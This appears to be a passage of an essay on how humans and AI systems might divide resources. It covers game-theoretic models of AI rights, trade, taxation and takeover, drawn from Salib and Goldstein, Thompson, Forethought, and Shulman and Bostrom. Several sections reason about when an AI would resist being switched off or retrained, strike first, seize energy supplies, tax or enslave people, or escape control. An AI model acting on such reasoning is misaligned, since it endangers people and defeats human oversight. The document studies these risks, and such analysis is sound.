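Insatiable agents can both gain from trade if they value parts of the supply differently. Suppose two agents each own 25 units of nearby energy and 25 units far away. The first values a nearby unit at 3 and a distant unit at 1, while the second values every unit at 1. If the first agent trades its 25 distant units for 20 nearby ones, the total value of its holdings rises from 100 to 135, and the other's rises from 50 to 55.

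Two agents might also find one use for a resource that serves both their goals. In Forethought's example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could build a society of blissful, wise beings. But Forethought doubts that linear views will often be compatible in this way, because each view's best use of resources is probably very specific.

Better ways to make binding agreements could also make threats more effective. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could commit to mistreating them unless he pays her. Whether or not he paid, Bob would then be worse off than if they had never met. Forethought isn't sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that such a system would last.

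### Should AIs own property?

AIs can't currently own property, and their developers can switch them off or retrain them at will. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that these conditions will make conflict more likely once AIs are capable enough to resist. In its model, people and an AI each get a payoff of 3,000 if they leave each other alone. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did.

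Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. People and AIs could then make many small trades that courts can enforce, such as computing power for a new vaccine. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends all future trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking at the start.

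This calculation gives future trades the same weight as present ones. With enough discounting, no number of trades is enough, although Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just increase the number needed. If each trade is worth a fraction *δ* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, cooperation can last with a discount of up to about 20% a year. With one trade a month, the limit is about 0.7% a year. The discount also has to include the chance that the other side will soon have nothing useful to sell.

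Even if peace is better for both sides, each may attack because it expects the other to. If future trade is worth 10,000, an AI should cooperate unless it thinks people are more than 83% likely to attack. If trade is worth only 5,100, a 10% chance of attack is enough to make it strike first. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose granting AIs rights early, before they are dangerous, to show that people intend to cooperate.

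On one view, people might have something to sell even to an AI that is better at every job. An AI searching for prime numbers could maintain its own servers, but that would take chips it would rather use to find primes, so it might pay people to do the maintenance. This works if the AI is short of chips. If it is short of energy, which people also need, it would do better to seize the power supply. The arrangement also fails if the AI can defeat people with almost no loss of resources.

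Critics could object that these rights would let AIs grow rich and then buy weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that in their model conflict is practically certain without rights, so at worst rights would delay it. They accept that a delay could leave people facing a much stronger opponent. To reduce this danger, they would require AIs to keep open records, forbid them to improve themselves without human oversight, and deny them a right to copy themselves freely. The penalty for breaking a rule would depend on how much power the AI had gained, even if it had not yet harmed anyone.

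The reply depends heavily on the claim that conflict is otherwise almost certain. If developers could make AIs that had little to gain by rebelling, people would have less reason to take the risk. The proposal also does little for people whom AIs outcompete lawfully. An AI that buys up energy at the market price breaks no contract, but people whose wages have fallen to the cost of running a digital mind couldn't afford to live without income from property or public support.

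### When nobody can punish the AI

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) considers an AI that may be too strong for any government to punish. The AI doesn't care about people but wants zinc, which they produce. Thompson weakens people's position step by step.

1. If people can punish theft, and doing so costs them less than letting it happen, the AI buys the zinc.
2. If they can't punish it but can move to a rival AI's territory, a patient AI takes only part of the zinc so that they stay.
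3. If they can't leave, a patient AI taxes them but leaves them enough to keep producing.
4. If the AI has only one chance to take zinc, people can produce just enough for themselves. An AI that is willing to wait a little will then pay in advance for more.

The worst outcome in Thompson's model needs three conditions at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't escape, and the AI is short-sighted.

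Suppose the AI gets *S* by taking everything now, *T* each period by taxing, and only *s* in each period after it has taken everything. It prefers to tax if its discount factor *δ* satisfies

*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

If *S* is 100, *T* is 60 and *s* is 10, the AI needs a *δ* of only about 0.44, so it will tax people even if it values next year's zinc half as much as this year's. Thompson expects AIs to be patient, because a program with backups can exist indefinitely.

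But the result depends on people producing something that the AI can't easily replace. If the AI could take over the mines and use its own machines to get 60 units in each later period, *s* would equal *T*. The required *δ* would then be 1, and no AI that discounts the future at all would choose to tax. Thompson argues that people would remain useful because the AI would have better uses for its computing power. That may be true of mining zinc, but being useful doesn't protect people whose land or sunlight is worth more to the AI than anything they could make with it.

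The outcomes that Thompson calls better than catastrophe can still be very bad. The same reasoning applies to an AI that enslaves people but gives them food, education and healthcare because they then produce more. Self-interest would keep the AI from pointless cruelty but wouldn't lead it to free them.

### Competing to write the rules

An institution that decides who gets what is itself worth controlling. If a committee allocates 60 surplus units, two insatiable agents have a reason to spend resources influencing it. In the standard contest model, they would together use up half the value of the prize. If a rule instead gives each agent 30 units and neither can change it, they have nothing to gain by lobbying. A rule that is hard to change therefore reduces this kind of competition, but it is also hard to correct if it turns out to be unfair.

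Voting has its own risks. Forethought points out that a majority could ban things it cares little about but that matter a great deal to a minority. Digital minds could rewrite property law if they could vote and greatly outnumbered people. Without the vote, they might fear that people would tax away everything they owned.

Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on votes for AIs. They note that non-citizens can't vote in many elections, yet governments rarely tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because that would destroy the benefits of trading with them. This protection depends on how valuable the trade is, so it could fail for AIs while people are stronger, or for people once AIs are the stronger side.

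Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority live well and want to uphold the agreement, including when they design their successors. The strongest agents would then enforce the rules because they wanted to, so people wouldn't have to overpower them. But developers would have to give these minds values that lasted through many generations of redesign, and a few minds that escaped control and kept expanding could still end up with most of the resources.

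The plan also raises the question of whether it is right to design a mind to consent to its place in society. Many people would object to parents who engineered a child's preferences in this way. Shulman and Bostrom reply that there may be no neutral default for a digital mind's preferences. Its developers have to give it some, and might reasonably choose ones that lead to a better outcome.
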